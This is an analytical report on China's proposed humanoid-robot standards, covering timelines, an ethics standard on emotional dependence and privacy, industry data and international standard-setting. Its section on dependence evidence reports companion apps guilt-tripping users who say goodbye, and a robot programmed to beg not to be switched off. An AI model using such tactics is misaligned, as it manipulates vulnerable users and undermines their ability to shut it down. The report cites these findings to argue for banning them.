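All nine projects are on an 18-month cycle, according to AiSeek's *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), an automated news digest. That is six months less than the general rules for mandatory standards allow. The cycle has not started yet. MIIT's one-week comment period covers only whether the projects should go ahead. SAC then has to assess them and ask for comments again, and the 18 months begin only if it approves them and issues a plan. After the government publishes the standards, makers get a transition period, which trade rules normally put at six months or more.

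*国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) shows what happens when the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves such projects. In this notice, SAC issued plans for 29 other mandatory standards, including one on the safety of AI agents, and told the responsible ministries to organise the drafting, consult widely and keep strictly to the schedule.

If SAC issued the humanoid plan in March 2027, the drafts would be due in September 2028. With two months for approval and six for transition, the standards would take effect around May 2029. If they overran their schedule by the same proportion as MIIT's five industry standards did, they would take effect around May 2030.

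MIIT and the state assets regulator want industry to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, Xinhua reported. AiSeek expects China to produce more than 100,000 that year. Even if output then stayed level, makers would build about 340,000 humanoids between January 2026 and May 2029. New mandatory standards usually apply only to products made after they take effect, so most of these robots would never have to meet them.

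Robot makers still have duties under China's Product Quality Law, which requires products to be free of unreasonable dangers to people, and a maker can be liable if its defective robot injures someone. But a court applies that law after the injury, and without an agreed test for a safe stop, it would have to decide case by case what a careful maker should have done. SAC could shorten the wait for mandatory standards by approving those on electrical safety and chargers first, since they can draw most on standards for other products. The mechanical standard needs more time, but hospitals and factories could write a voluntary version of its stop test into their contracts in the meantime.

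## Ethics, privacy and emotional dependence

The ethics standard, one of MIIT's nine projects, deals with non-physical harms, such as a robot filming someone undressing or a lonely person coming to depend on a robot. MIIT has not published any draft clauses, but Xinhua's summary of 2 December lists what they should cover.

Companion humanoids had become a commercial product in China only five months earlier. On 30 June 2026 UBTech launched the U1, a series of lifelike robots starting at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600). By 8 July it had more than 13,300 pre-orders, over ten times the company's sales of full-size humanoids in 2025, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). Two industry bodies responded with an initiative urging makers of such robots to practise "technology for good". UBTech said its robots offered emotional companionship and were "not boyfriends,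 girlfriends or partners". Stan reports that the company is now helping to draft the ethics standard, along with Unitree and AgiBot.

### What the proposed standard would require

Stan says the standard is aimed at humanoids that work closely with people in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services. Xinhua mentions these settings only as the reason for the standard, so a warehouse robot might have to comply too.

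A robot would have to keep reminding users that it is a robot as long as it is on. A lit sign could do this continuously, while a spoken notice would have to be repeated at intervals. A care home would probably want both, because some residents can't see a sign and others can't hear a voice.

The standard would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and ban robots from inducing emotional dependence. MIIT acknowledges that companionship has benefits, especially for older people, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026). The drafters therefore have to decide how much companionship is excessive.

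Users would get a one-key control that turns off the robot's emotional mode. This is easy to build if a separate program chooses the robot's smiles and tone of voice. It is harder if one large language model writes everything the robot says, because the warmth is then part of the wording. The key could instruct the model to answer briefly and never claim to have feelings, but models don't always follow instructions. The drafters also have to decide whether the switch should stop the robot from reading the user's emotions or only from displaying emotion. UBTech says the U1 recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. A nurse might want a robot to keep detecting distress after it stops acting like a friend.

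The proposed rules would require users to confirm intimate contact with a robot beforehand, but the published reports don't define "intimate". *China proposes new rules to regulate humanoid robot emotional bonds* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, describes the rule as covering any physical contact. Under that reading, a robot couldn't steady a resident who was about to fall without prior confirmation. Even a narrower rule would need an exception for emergencies. It would also have to cover people with severe dementia, for whom a relative or nurse might need to confirm.

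The robot would have to protect privacy automatically in private settings, which presumably include bathrooms and bedrooms. If it uses its camera to recognise a bathroom, it has already filmed the room. The owner could instead mark private rooms on the robot's map so that it closes its camera at the door, but it may then be unable to see the person inside. Sensors that measure only distance would let it move around without taking ordinary pictures.

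Robots would have to obtain informed consent before collecting data, encrypt biometric data, and delete stored data within set time limits. Consent is difficult in a home because the robot also records visitors, who have not given it. The New Statesman adds that users under 14 would need a parent's consent, but this rule may add little because China's Personal Information Protection Law has required the same for children's data since 2021.

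When an owner scraps a robot, someone would have to destroy its data irreversibly. If the robot encrypts everything it stores, erasing the key makes the data unreadable, but this doesn't affect any copies on the maker's servers.

Each robot would carry a code that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace an ethics incident to whoever is responsible. Makers would also have to keep basic safety and care functions out of paid upgrades, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. A company could not, for example, charge a monthly fee for collision avoidance.

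### The science ministry's guidelines

On 30 November, two days before MIIT's proposal, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines covering intelligent robots of any shape. Their rule on identity resembles MIIT's. According to Xinhua, robots should carry an obvious sign that they are robots, and developers must not hide this or make them imitate people misleadingly.

The guidelines go further on human oversight, requiring that people be able to take control of a robot as well as suspend or terminate its operation. If a robot keeps learning after it leaves the laboratory, its developers must specify which decisions it may make alone and when a person must confirm. They should also reassess the risks after a major update or a move to a new setting. Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that wrote the guidelines, told Science and Technology Daily that developers can sometimes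 roll back an algorithm's mistake in software, but a robot's mistake may be an irreversible physical act.

Developers of robots for children, older people or disabled people should carry out a special risk assessment and design against over-reliance and emotional manipulation. If a robot is meant for long-term companionship, they also have to assess how hard it would be for a user to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

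In December 2024 the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its robot for children, would stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to children who thought of Moxie as a friend. A good exit plan would keep some of a robot's functions working without its maker, or at least give families plenty of warning.

The guidelines are not directly binding. People's Daily reported that they are a reference for research institutions and researchers, the same status that the ministry gave its 2024 guidelines on brain-computer interfaces. The new guidelines could still influence research through the 2023 measures on science ethics review, which make universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies responsible for reviewing their own work. Organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research must have an ethics committee.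 The measures apply to research with human participants or personal data, so a company that tests a companion robot on care home residents needs a review. Its committee could use the guidelines to decide what to ask.

| Document | Whom it binds | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines for robot research | Nobody directly | Published 30 November 2026, for reference |
| Science ethics review measures | Organisations whose research needs an ethics review | Since December 2023 |
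| Proposed ethics standard | Anyone who makes, sells or imports the humanoids it covers in China | Around May 2029 if it keeps to schedule |

Until then, companion robots are mostly subject to general product and data laws. Earlier in 2026, China also banned minors from using virtual partners in AI chatbots, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Those rules may already cover a robot that talks through an online chatbot.

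### Evidence on emotional dependence

UBTech planned to deliver the first U1 robots in September 2026, so few people can have lived with one for more than three months. No published trial appears to have measured dependence on a humanoid companion. The closest evidence comes from studies of chatbots and simpler robots.

In a 2025 trial, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less with other people. This doesn't prove that heavier use caused these differences, because the participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more.

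The researchers did assign the type of conversation, and its effect was less obvious. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. If the same is true of robots, switching off the emotional mode might do little to prevent dependence, since people can also come to rely on a robot for practical advice.

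There is stronger evidence that particular techniques keep people talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps in 2025. In more than a third of cases the app replied manipulatively, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The experiments measured how long people stayed in one conversation, not long-term dependence.

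Robots can also do some good. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial of PARO, a robotic baby seal, involving 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. For ten weeks, residents had sessions with a working seal, sessions with the same seal switched off, or their usual care. Residents with the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than those whose seal was switched off. On a standard questionnaire, agitation did not differ between the groups, although video recordings showed less of it with the working seal than with usual care. The trial did not measure dependence, but a similar design would suit humanoids. Comparing the same robot with its emotional mode on and off would separate the effect of its behaviour from that of its body.

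Some users may find it hard to press the emotional switch. In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues in Germany asked people to turn off a small humanoid after spending time with it. They had programmed the robot to beg 43 of the participants not to, and 13 of those 43 left it on. The ethics standard should therefore ban robots from objecting when someone tries to press the switch.

### Which duties an inspector can check

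The identity notice is one of the easiest duties to check. In an afternoon, an inspector can restart one robot, disconnect it from the network, try each mode and check whether the notice still appears. Two laboratories should get the same result. But the test can't show that users understand the notice, since a resident with dementia could read "I am a robot" and still mistake the machine for a grandson.

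To check directly whether a robot induces dependence, a laboratory would need a long trial with many people. It could give them all the same model of robot, with the emotional mode on for half of them and off for the rest, then compare the two groups' scores on a dependence questionnaire. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation), it would need about 390 people in each group. At the U1's starting price, 780 robots would cost more than 90 million yuan. Detecting a medium difference (half a standard deviation) would take about 126 robots and 15 million yuan. Reusing the robots for several rounds of participants would cost less, but the maker might update the software before the last round finished.

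The other duties fall between these two:

| Duty | Possible test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying data at scrapping | Try to recover data from a scrapped robot | Misses copies on servers |
| Protecting private settings | Take the robot into different rooms and examine what it stored | It may fail in unfamiliar homes |
| Confirming intimate contact | Have actors refuse, or change their minds halfway | Needs a definition of "intimate" |
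| Emotional switch | Give the same prompts with the mode on and off, and have people rate the replies without knowing which is which | Needs a definition of "emotional mode" |
| Limiting companionship | Measure hours of use | No agreed limit, and people's needs differ |

Every requirement in a mandatory standard has to be verifiable, so a bare ban on inducing dependence should not make it into the final text. The science ministry's guidelines ban optimising for attachment, which is more practical because it concerns what the maker does rather than what the user feels. An inspector could check whether usage time is among the model's training objectives or the product team's targets. This wouldn't catch every case, since training a model on users' ratings could produce a flattering robot that people find hard to leave, even if the maker didn't intend it.

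Behavioural tests could fill part of that gap. An inspector could say goodbye to the robot a thousand times, in different words and moods, and count how often it tried to keep the conversation going. The standard could also require a reminder after long use. In December 2025, China's cyberspace regulator proposed that human-like chatbots give one after two hours of continuous use. Rules like these would be crude, but a maker would know beforehand whether its robot complied.

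### The dispute over fixed minimums

The main argument for binding rules is that a careful company can otherwise lose out to its competitors. If one maker's robot lets users leave easily and a rival's makes them feel guilty, the rival may be able to report more hours of use to its investors. A minimum requirement for all makers removes that advantage. Buyers also can't see whether a robot encrypts images of their faces, and many of the people the standard is meant to protect did not choose the robot. A review of the ethics of selling lifelike humanoids, in Lingnan University's repository, concludes that existing rules are no longer adequate for the risks concerning responsibility, privacy and emotional dependence.

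The critics' best point is that "excessive" may be too vague. Without a definition, two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same robot, and a cautious maker might remove the warmth that helps isolated older people. Officials would also be free to act for other reasons. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that some researchers and Chinese social media users connect the proposal with the country's falling marriage and birth rates, though MIIT has not given this as a reason.

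The burden on small firms depends on how expensive the tests are. If testing one model cost a million yuan, UBTech could spread that over its U1 pre-orders at about 75 yuan a robot, while a company that sold 100 robots would pay 10,000 yuan for each. The identity notice and the goodbye test would cost far less than a million yuan. A compulsory trial of emotional dependence would cost much more, and probably only the largest makers could then afford to sell companion robots.

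It is harder to judge whether the standard would widen state access to data from people's homes. China's Data Security Law already obliges companies to cooperate when police or state security bodies lawfully request data. Deletion deadlines would leave companies with less data to hand over, but the permanent code could leave them with more if a register linked it to a household and to the robot's activity. Encryption that protects data from thieves would not protect it from an official request if the maker holds the key. The clauses to look for in MIIT's draft are therefore those on where the robot stores its data and who holds the keys. If a rule kept both inside the robot, the maker would have little data to hand over.

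## Effects on China's robot industry so far

China's humanoid robot industry grew very quickly in 2026, but the new standards can't have caused much of that growth. The humanoid committee's first industry standards took effect on 16 November, and the six national standards don't take effect until April 2027. It is too early to measure their effect on costs or competition, but it is possible to work out who stands to gain or lose.

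### Cheaper parts, shared data and comparable tests

Yin Chengxin of the committee's secretariat told Yang that the main value of standards is to let companies divide the work instead of each doing everything alone. Suppose it costs a supplier 2 million yuan to design and tool up for one version of a joint. If five robot makers each want their own version and each buy 1,000 joints, that cost comes to 2,000 yuan a joint. If all five accept the same version, it falls to 400 yuan. A robot with 25 such joints then costs 40,000 yuan less to make.

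Small makers have the most to gain from this, since 1,000 joints are enough for only 40 robots at 25 joints each. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026. At the same number of joints per robot, it could spread the 2 million yuan over more than 240,000 joints without any standard, at about 8 yuan a joint.

Even the largest companies are short of training data, so shared formats could help everyone. China Youth Daily reported in October 2026 that robots need around ten million hours of real-world data for a breakthrough like ChatGPT's, and that the world has at most about a million usable, high-quality hours. The Beijing innovation centre's training base can record 180,000 hours a year, so working alone it would need 55 years to collect ten million. China had more than 70 training grounds by June. If all of them matched Beijing's capacity and could use one another's recordings,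 they would collect ten million hours in under ten months.

The research institute CAICT found that many robot training grounds have set up the same tasks, that their real output is limited and that too little data is exchanged. Shi Mingwei, who manages products at the Beijing base, said that 10,000 hours of good data may matter more than a million hours of repetition. A common format would make good recordings easier to trade, but it wouldn't stop 70 training grounds from all recording the same task, such as parcel sorting. The NDRC plans to coordinate the grounds, which could do more to reduce duplication.

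Tests with comparable results could help robot makers as well as buyers. Zhu Jie of AgiBot told the Economic Information Daily that the AI committee's benchmark method lets companies compare technical approaches and lowers development costs. For example, a maker might find out early that a rival's cheaper approach works as well as its own.

### Early choices, large drafters and the price of testing

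A standard can lock in a design too early. Suppose one specified a connector that carries 20 amps at 48 volts, or 960 watts. If makers later wanted joints that draw 1,500 watts, they would have to abandon the standard and its cheap common parts, or accept weaker robots. Yin says the committee wants to revise standards faster. Faster revisions would probably limit the damage more than trying to get every connector right the first time.

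Another worry is that large companies will write the standards to suit themselves. AgiBot and Unitree, whose founders are vice-chairmen of the committee, hold about three-quarters of the world market, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). But they may be just as likely to ignore an interface standard as to shape it, because AgiBot gains little from a common joint and Unitree designs its own motors and gearboxes. If they ignored it, parts makers would have to choose between designing for the two biggest customers and designing for everyone else.

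A deployment programme that MIIT and the state assets regulator started in June could widen the gap. The two bodies promised to favour regions and companies that do well in the programme when it comes to "policies, standards and projects", Xinhua reported. They also support participants joining the humanoid committee's work. A company that already has factory customers can therefore gain more say over the standards than a start-up without any.

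Testing costs are hardest on small firms, and redesigning a robot to pass may cost more than the testing fee. An industry insider told Southern Metropolis Daily that certifying a robot for several markets means reworking its design from the start to fit each certification body's rules. Some Chinese makers have had overseas factory orders delayed because their robots did not meet requirements for mechanical protection, data storage or radio equipment.

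Hangzhou is trying to share the burden. In August 2026 its market regulator set up an alliance that brings together testing, certification and trial production. During a trial run, the alliance developed and checked 76 test methods that no existing standard covered, according to Hangzhou Daily. Small companies therefore don't have to invent their own tests, though they presumably still have to pay to run them. The alliance also works with the German testing company TÜV Rheinland so that makers can deal with compliance while still designing a robot.

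### Five counts of the same half-year

MIIT counted more than 330 humanoid models in January 2026 and more than 400 by July, over half the world total. Wei Wei, head of the ministry's science and technology department, said on 19 October that humanoid production had passed 40,000 by the end of June and should exceed 100,000 for the year, according to China.org.cn's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026). If the 40,000 were all made in 2026, factories would have to build about 60,000 in the second half of the year, 50% more than in the first.

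Independent estimates for the first half are much lower. ChinaTechNews compares three counts. *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) gives IDC's count, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest, which comes from a Chinese industry body.

| Who counted | Chinese shipments | World shipments |
|---|---|---|
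| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | – | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | More than 19,000 (77.9%) | About 24,400, from the share |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | – |
| Committee of 100 | More than 40,000 (97%) | About 41,000, from the share |

The Chinese industry bodies may use a broader definition of a humanoid that includes more wheeled or small models, but that can't fully explain the difference. A broader definition should also have raised the number of foreign robots, yet the Committee of 100's figures leave about 1,200 robots for the rest of the world, while IDC's leave about 5,400. At least one of the two has probably miscounted, and the committee may have missed foreign robots.

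The counts agree better on growth. Counterpoint's total was up by nearly 300% on a year earlier, so the market almost quadrupled.

### Leading firms, exports and prices

AgiBot's revenue was nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 billion in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its 9,700 robots made up 43.1% of the world market by Counterpoint's count, but would make up only about 24% by the Committee of 100's. Unitree's revenue rose 56% to 1.817 billion yuan in the first nine months, and its net profit was 387 million.

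If the top two hold three-quarters of Counterpoint's total, all other makers worldwide shipped about 5,600 robots combined. China alone has around 140 makers of complete humanoids, so the average one outside the top two shipped at most about 40 in six months. Companies that small would benefit most from common parts, but compulsory tests would also hurt them most.

Exports rose by 210%, roughly tripling, in the first quarter of 2026, Xu Xiaolan of the Chinese Institute of Electronics told China Electronics News. The report does not give the number of robots exported, and a small increase in number can be a large percentage if few were exported before.

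Prices were falling before the humanoid committee existed. Unitree launched its G1 at 99,000 yuan in May 2024 and the lighter R1 at 39,900 yuan in July 2025. Three months later, Noetix Robotics offered a child-sized humanoid for 9,998 yuan. Robots for factory work cost much more. AgiBot's first-half revenue was about 200,000 yuan per humanoid shipped, probably above its average price because the revenue includes other products and services. Southern Metropolis Daily puts the cost of a complete Chinese robot at 30% to 50% of a comparable foreign one.

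There is no sign yet of the shake-out that MERICS thought the committee might cause. The number of models rose from 330 to more than 400 in half a year, which suggests that the field is still getting more crowded, as the NDRC warned in 2025. Some companies have failed. In October 2025 Chinese media reported that OneStar Robotics, a start-up with ties to the carmaker Geely, had broken up months after its founding. But the best-known takeovers have targeted companies in other industries rather than rival robot makers. AgiBot moved in 2025 to take control of Swancor, a listed materials company, and UBTech agreed to buy a controlling stake in Fenglong, which makes parts for garden machinery. There seems to be no reliable count of closures or mergers for 2026.

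### Many robots, few factory customers

China accounted for most of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025. Xu put its share at 90%, while 环球网 gives 84.7%. The Chinese market for industrial humanoids is still small, however. IDC estimated it at about 2.11 billion yuan in 2025, roughly what AgiBot alone earned from all its products in the first half of 2026. Most of these industrial humanoids were on demonstration lines or in trials.

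IDC valued China's market for industrial robots with embodied AI at 5.74 billion yuan. Humanoids made up 37% of that, and most of the rest came from conventional industrial robots with AI added.

The 90% and the 2.11 billion yuan are compatible because IDC's figure leaves out exports and sales to laboratories, shops and entertainers. Xiao Xiangjiang, chairman of the robot company Chaoneng, said the customers for general-purpose humanoids are mainly universities, model factories and exhibitions, whose orders are small and scattered. A company can therefore lead the world in shipments even if few factories use its robots every day.

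Who buys the robots also affects how much standards matter. A university that buys one robot for experiments doesn't need a success rate measured in a standard way, and may even prefer an unusual design. A factory that might buy 500 needs to know how often they fail and whether it can get replacement robot hands from another supplier. If most customers remain universities and exhibitions, the standards will probably change little.

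### The June deployment programme

On 9 June 2026 MIIT and the state assets regulator, which oversees the central government's companies, announced a programme to bring in more of the second kind of customer. They addressed it to ten provinces and large cities and to the central state companies. Under the joint notice, each project goes through four steps:

1. A user, such as a factory, opens a real workstation to robots and sets measurable targets.
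2. The user forms a group with a robot maker, suppliers and research institutes, which trains robots at that workstation.
3. The user or an outside tester measures the success rate, the gain in efficiency, safety and whether the robot is worth its cost.
4. If the robot passes, the local government or state company puts it to work at similar sites.

The two bodies encourage leasing and payment by results as alternatives to buying the robots, and want provinces to try out insurance for humanoids. They also told regions and state companies to leave room for upgrades, and a way to withdraw, where the technology changes quickly. According to an official explanation in China Electronics News (2026), shared training sites should keep companies from building duplicates.

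By the end of 2026, the two bodies want humanoids in regular use in a range of representative settings, at least 100 high-value uses, and the ability to deploy robots at "the 10,000-unit scale". Press reports often made the last aim sound firmer. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) describes it as more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use, and *From dance to factory floor* (Tian, 2026) describes it as support for deploying 10,000. The Chinese text refers to a capability (能力), which is easier to achieve and harder to check than actual deployment.

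The quotas allow a rough estimate of what reaching 10,000 robots would take. Each of the ten regions had to choose at least 20 settings, and each participating state company at least 10. The example in the official planning template uses ten robots in one setting. At that rate, the regions' minimum comes to 2,000 robots. The other 8,000 would need 80 state companies at their minimum quota, which is most of the roughly 100 that the regulator oversees. Robot dogs also count under the template, so the 10,000 robots might not all be humanoids.

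China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* argues that the quotas and the duty to copy whatever works make the programme a state-led way to scale up, not another demonstration. Shao Hao, director of the robotics lab at the phone maker Vivo, told Tian that six months is short but that a concentrated effort could help the industry converge faster on workable designs. Critics of early standards worry that an industry can converge on the wrong design, though the programme does test designs on real jobs before spreading them.

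Regions and companies had to report their results by 30 November. MIIT does not appear to have published any totals by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether the programme met its aims. The best-documented case started before the programme. The Economic Information Daily reported that AgiBot broadcast one of its G2 robots working for eight hours on a tablet production line in Nanchang, and planned to have 100 of them at work in the third quarter. An eight-hour shift is much better evidence of practical ability than a dance performance, although AgiBot chose which day to show.

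### A 99% task and a 90% standard

The sample task in the planning template is plugging test connectors into battery packs. The robot must succeed 99% of the time, be accurate to half a millimetre and take at most 15 seconds each time. By comparison, the October standards set a 90% success rate for one-armed grasps of rigid objects. People do this work now, and they risk an electric arc because the plugs carry several hundred volts. It is hard to automate with ordinary machinery because the factory makes many kinds of pack in small batches.

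The difference determines whether the robot is worth having. Suppose a technician needs three minutes to clear each failure, and the robot stands idle meanwhile. At 99%, a robot fails about once in 25 minutes of work, so ten robots keep one technician busy. At 90%, it fails every two and a half minutes, so ten robots need five or six technicians and handle half as many packs. Matching the output of the better robots would take about 20 robots and 11 technicians, which may be as many people as did the job by hand.

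The template's figures are also not quite consistent. It requires 98% accuracy in recognising packs, cables and plugs, but a 99% success rate for the whole operation. If every recognition mistake caused a failure, a robot with 98% accuracy could not reach 99% success. It would need to notice its mistakes and look again. If the second look were independent of the first, both would be wrong only once in 2,500 times.

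The comparison is a little unfair, because the national standard's 90% is a minimum for humanoids in general. A robot that handles the same few plugs all day can practise them far more than a household robot can practise everything in a kitchen. But a factory still can't use the national figure to decide what to buy. The June programme therefore has each user set its own conditions, so the tests fit the job but their results can't be compared between factories.

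### What can be credited to the standards

The identity code has had the clearest effect of any humanoid standard so far. More than 28,000 robots had one by June, Xinhua reported. Makers have adopted this standard voluntarily, but it is easy to adopt because they can give a robot a number without changing any parts.

Certificates are weaker evidence of the 2026 standards' effects, because several ministries launched China's robot certification scheme, known as CR, in 2016. AgiBot's two-legged A3 received a CR certificate in August 2026, according to 紫牛新闻's *智元远征A3斩获全球权威认证，中国人形机器人整机安全再上新台阶* (2026). In the same month, the state-backed innovation centre in Shanghai signed up to have its whole range certified, including its dexterous hands. Neither case is a result of the 2026 standards, but both suggest that companies will pay for a voluntary certificate if they think it helps them sell robots.

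Parts will probably be certified under the new standards before whole humanoids are. 中金在线 reports that the industry standards for joints and hands already cover testing, while the Securities Times reports that work on the national test methods for whole humanoids only began in August.

Tenders would be stronger evidence, because a buyer who cites a standard is relying on it. Humanoid Guide's *China Unveils National Humanoid Robot Standard System* suggested that the February system could eventually influence purchasing, certification and compatibility between suppliers. By early December, no tender or contract citing the October or November standards seems to have come to light, and no company seems to have announced a design change to meet them, but three weeks is too short for either. Companies that helped draft the standards could have adjusted their designs earlier without saying so, but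 such changes would be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering.

The June programme is a partial exception. MIIT and the state assets regulator told participants to apply key standards and to use the identity code rules as a reference. The notice came out five months before the five industry standards, so it can't have required anyone to follow them at the start. A second round in 2027 could require participants to follow them.

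Analysts whose reports 中财网 summarised on 3 December expect the November standards to benefit testing laboratories, makers of consistent parts and companies that build training grounds before robot makers. This is plausible because a laboratory can sell a test as soon as a standard exists, while a robot maker still needs a robot that passes. An earlier summary on the same site predicted that makers with repeatable test records would get onto buyers' lists more easily. These are forecasts by people who follow the companies' shares, and the share prices already partly reflect the expected benefits.

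Joints may offer the best early evidence of the standard system's effects. If the interface standard works, robot makers should switch joint suppliers more often in 2027, and joint prices should fall faster than prices of parts without a common interface, such as battery packs. If all these prices fall at about the same rate, the more likely cause is that factories are making more robots.

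## Effects on foreign companies and international standards

A foreign company can sell a humanoid robot in China today without meeting any of the new standards, because the published ones are voluntary and the mandatory ones are still proposals. It still needs type approval for the robot's radio, as it would for other wireless equipment, and must follow China's data laws. If it trains its models abroad on recordings from Chinese factories or homes, China's rules on sending data out of the country also apply.

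The voluntary standards could still affect foreign companies through tenders. If a hospital's tender cites GB/T 48317, a German maker that bids would have to test its robot against the Chinese standard. A good foreign robot should pass, so interfaces could be a bigger obstacle. If Chinese suppliers build their joints to SJ/T 12356, a foreign maker that uses its own connector would have to redesign its robot or give up the cheapest parts.

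If the mandatory standards stay on schedule, they will also apply to foreign makers from about 2029. The cryptography standard is the hardest of them to plan for. If it requires Chinese ciphers, a foreign maker may have to rebuild how its robots receive commands and software updates.

### How a foreign company can take part

Chinese owners control every company on the humanoid robot committee, according to SESEC. Chinese law does not require members to be Chinese-owned. The Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, entitles foreign-invested companies to take part in standard-setting on equal terms. It covers companies set up in China with foreign money, so a foreign robot maker with no Chinese subsidiary can't rely on it.

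Foreign companies have several other ways in:

- They can comment on public drafts, though MIIT allowed only a week for comments on the nine mandatory projects.
- Their Chinese subsidiaries can apply to join national committees under SAC. The AI subcommittee has hundreds of company members, so a place there should be easier to get than one of the humanoid committee's 76 seats.
- They can work through a Chinese partner. Bosch has a joint venture with Galbot, for example, and Galbot is helping to draft the national test methods.
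- They can ask their own government to raise a draft at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

A seat on the committee is better than any of these. A member can propose its own connector when drafting starts, while an outsider first sees the connector when the draft comes out and has to persuade the drafters to change a design they have already agreed on. This problem is common in standards work outside China too. American makers of legged robots have helped draft ISO 25785-1, for example, and a small Chinese company that sent nobody would be at a similar disadvantage.

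### What trade rules require

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade has its strictest rules for mandatory standards. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, a government has to base its own standard on it, unless the international one would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. When a government notifies other members of a departure, it has to consider their comments, and the WTO recommends giving them at least 60 days to respond. A code of practice sets similar duties for voluntary standards.

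Governments have won cases under these rules. In 2002 Peru defeated the European Union, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species although an international food standard allowed the name for other species if a qualifier was added. But the WTO's appeal body has not been able to hear new cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can stall by appealing. China and the EU, but not the United States, have joined a substitute arrangement for appeals.

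There are few international standards for humanoids that Chinese drafters could depart from. But ISO could publish one, ISO 25785-1, before China finishes its mandatory standard on mechanical safety. For industrial robots, China would then have to build on the ISO text or explain why it was unsuitable. Chinese drafters would have more freedom with humanoids for homes and care homes, which ISO 25785-1 doesn't cover.

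### From a Chinese standard to an international one

SAC represents China at ISO. To turn a Chinese standard into an international one, it would normally go through these steps:

1. SAC sends a proposal to the right committee, which for robots is ISO/TC 299. It can attach the Chinese standard as a first draft.
2. The committee's members vote on whether to start. Two-thirds of those voting have to agree, and at least four or five countries have to supply experts.
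3. A working group of experts revises the draft, often heavily.
4. ISO's national members vote on the result. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. ISO makes final corrections and publishes the standard, often about three years after the start.

Each country has one vote on a draft international standard, however many robots it makes. If 30 countries vote, eight can block the draft. The EU's 27 members vote separately, so a minority of them could block a Chinese proposal that conflicted with European safety law.

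The IEC, which covers electrical technology, works in much the same way. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, has governments as members and lets companies join its technical work. Its study groups usually decide by consensus, and developing countries often adopt its recommendations as their own rules.

China has tried to fast-track a national standard at ISO before. In 2003 it ordered all Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country to use a Chinese encryption method called WAPI, but it postponed the order indefinitely in 2004 after American objections. It then submitted WAPI to ISO through a procedure that skips most of the drafting. In 2006 ISO's members rejected WAPI and chose a rival method from IEEE, the engineers' association, even though the Chinese market was already large.

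### "Chinese solutions" abroad

The humanoid committee wants to do better this time. Yin Chengxin of its secretariat told Yang that it plans to take part in and lead the writing of international standards, and to turn good "Chinese solutions" (中国方案) into international consensus. It also wants a say in how the world organises standards for humanoids, and for Chinese experts to speak up on safety, ethics and how people and robots live together. Yin described China as a provider of "international public goods", but also said it could reshape global competition in the field.

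Yin named no proposal at ISO, IEC or ITU and gave no dates, so the committee's progress is much less clear than its aim. The nearest finished example is IEC 63310, a Chinese-led standard that the IEC published in February 2025. It sets performance criteria for robots that help people, especially older people, in connected homes. It is not specific to humanoids or embodied AI, but it shows that a Chinese-led robot standard can pass the IEC's approval process.

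Yin mentioned datasets and life-cycle management as Chinese strengths to turn into standards. Dataset standards look like the better candidate for export, because international drafting has already started and few countries have their own. The life-cycle rules depend on a register run by a Chinese ministry's committee, and other governments are unlikely to want their robots in it.

### Europe's safety law

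Europe is the most popular foreign region for Chinese companies in this field. In April 2026 the consultancy EqualOcean looked at 182 Chinese embodied AI companies that had raised money that year. It found that 73 were active abroad, including 28 in Europe and 18 in South-East Asia.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The maker has to assess the robot's risks, design them out where possible, write a technical file and attach the CE mark. For most machines, the maker can do all this itself, but it needs an outside body if a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. A balance controller that kept learning after sale would clearly qualify if people's safety depended on it, but it is less clear whether one that stopped learning before sale would.

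The EU regulation requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks. A stop that makes a biped fall on someone would violate this, so makers have to solve this problem, for which Chinese drafters have yet to write a test. If the EU officially listed a standard suited to bipeds, compliance would be easier to show, because a robot that met the standard would be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Until then, each maker has to make its own case for compliance in the technical file.

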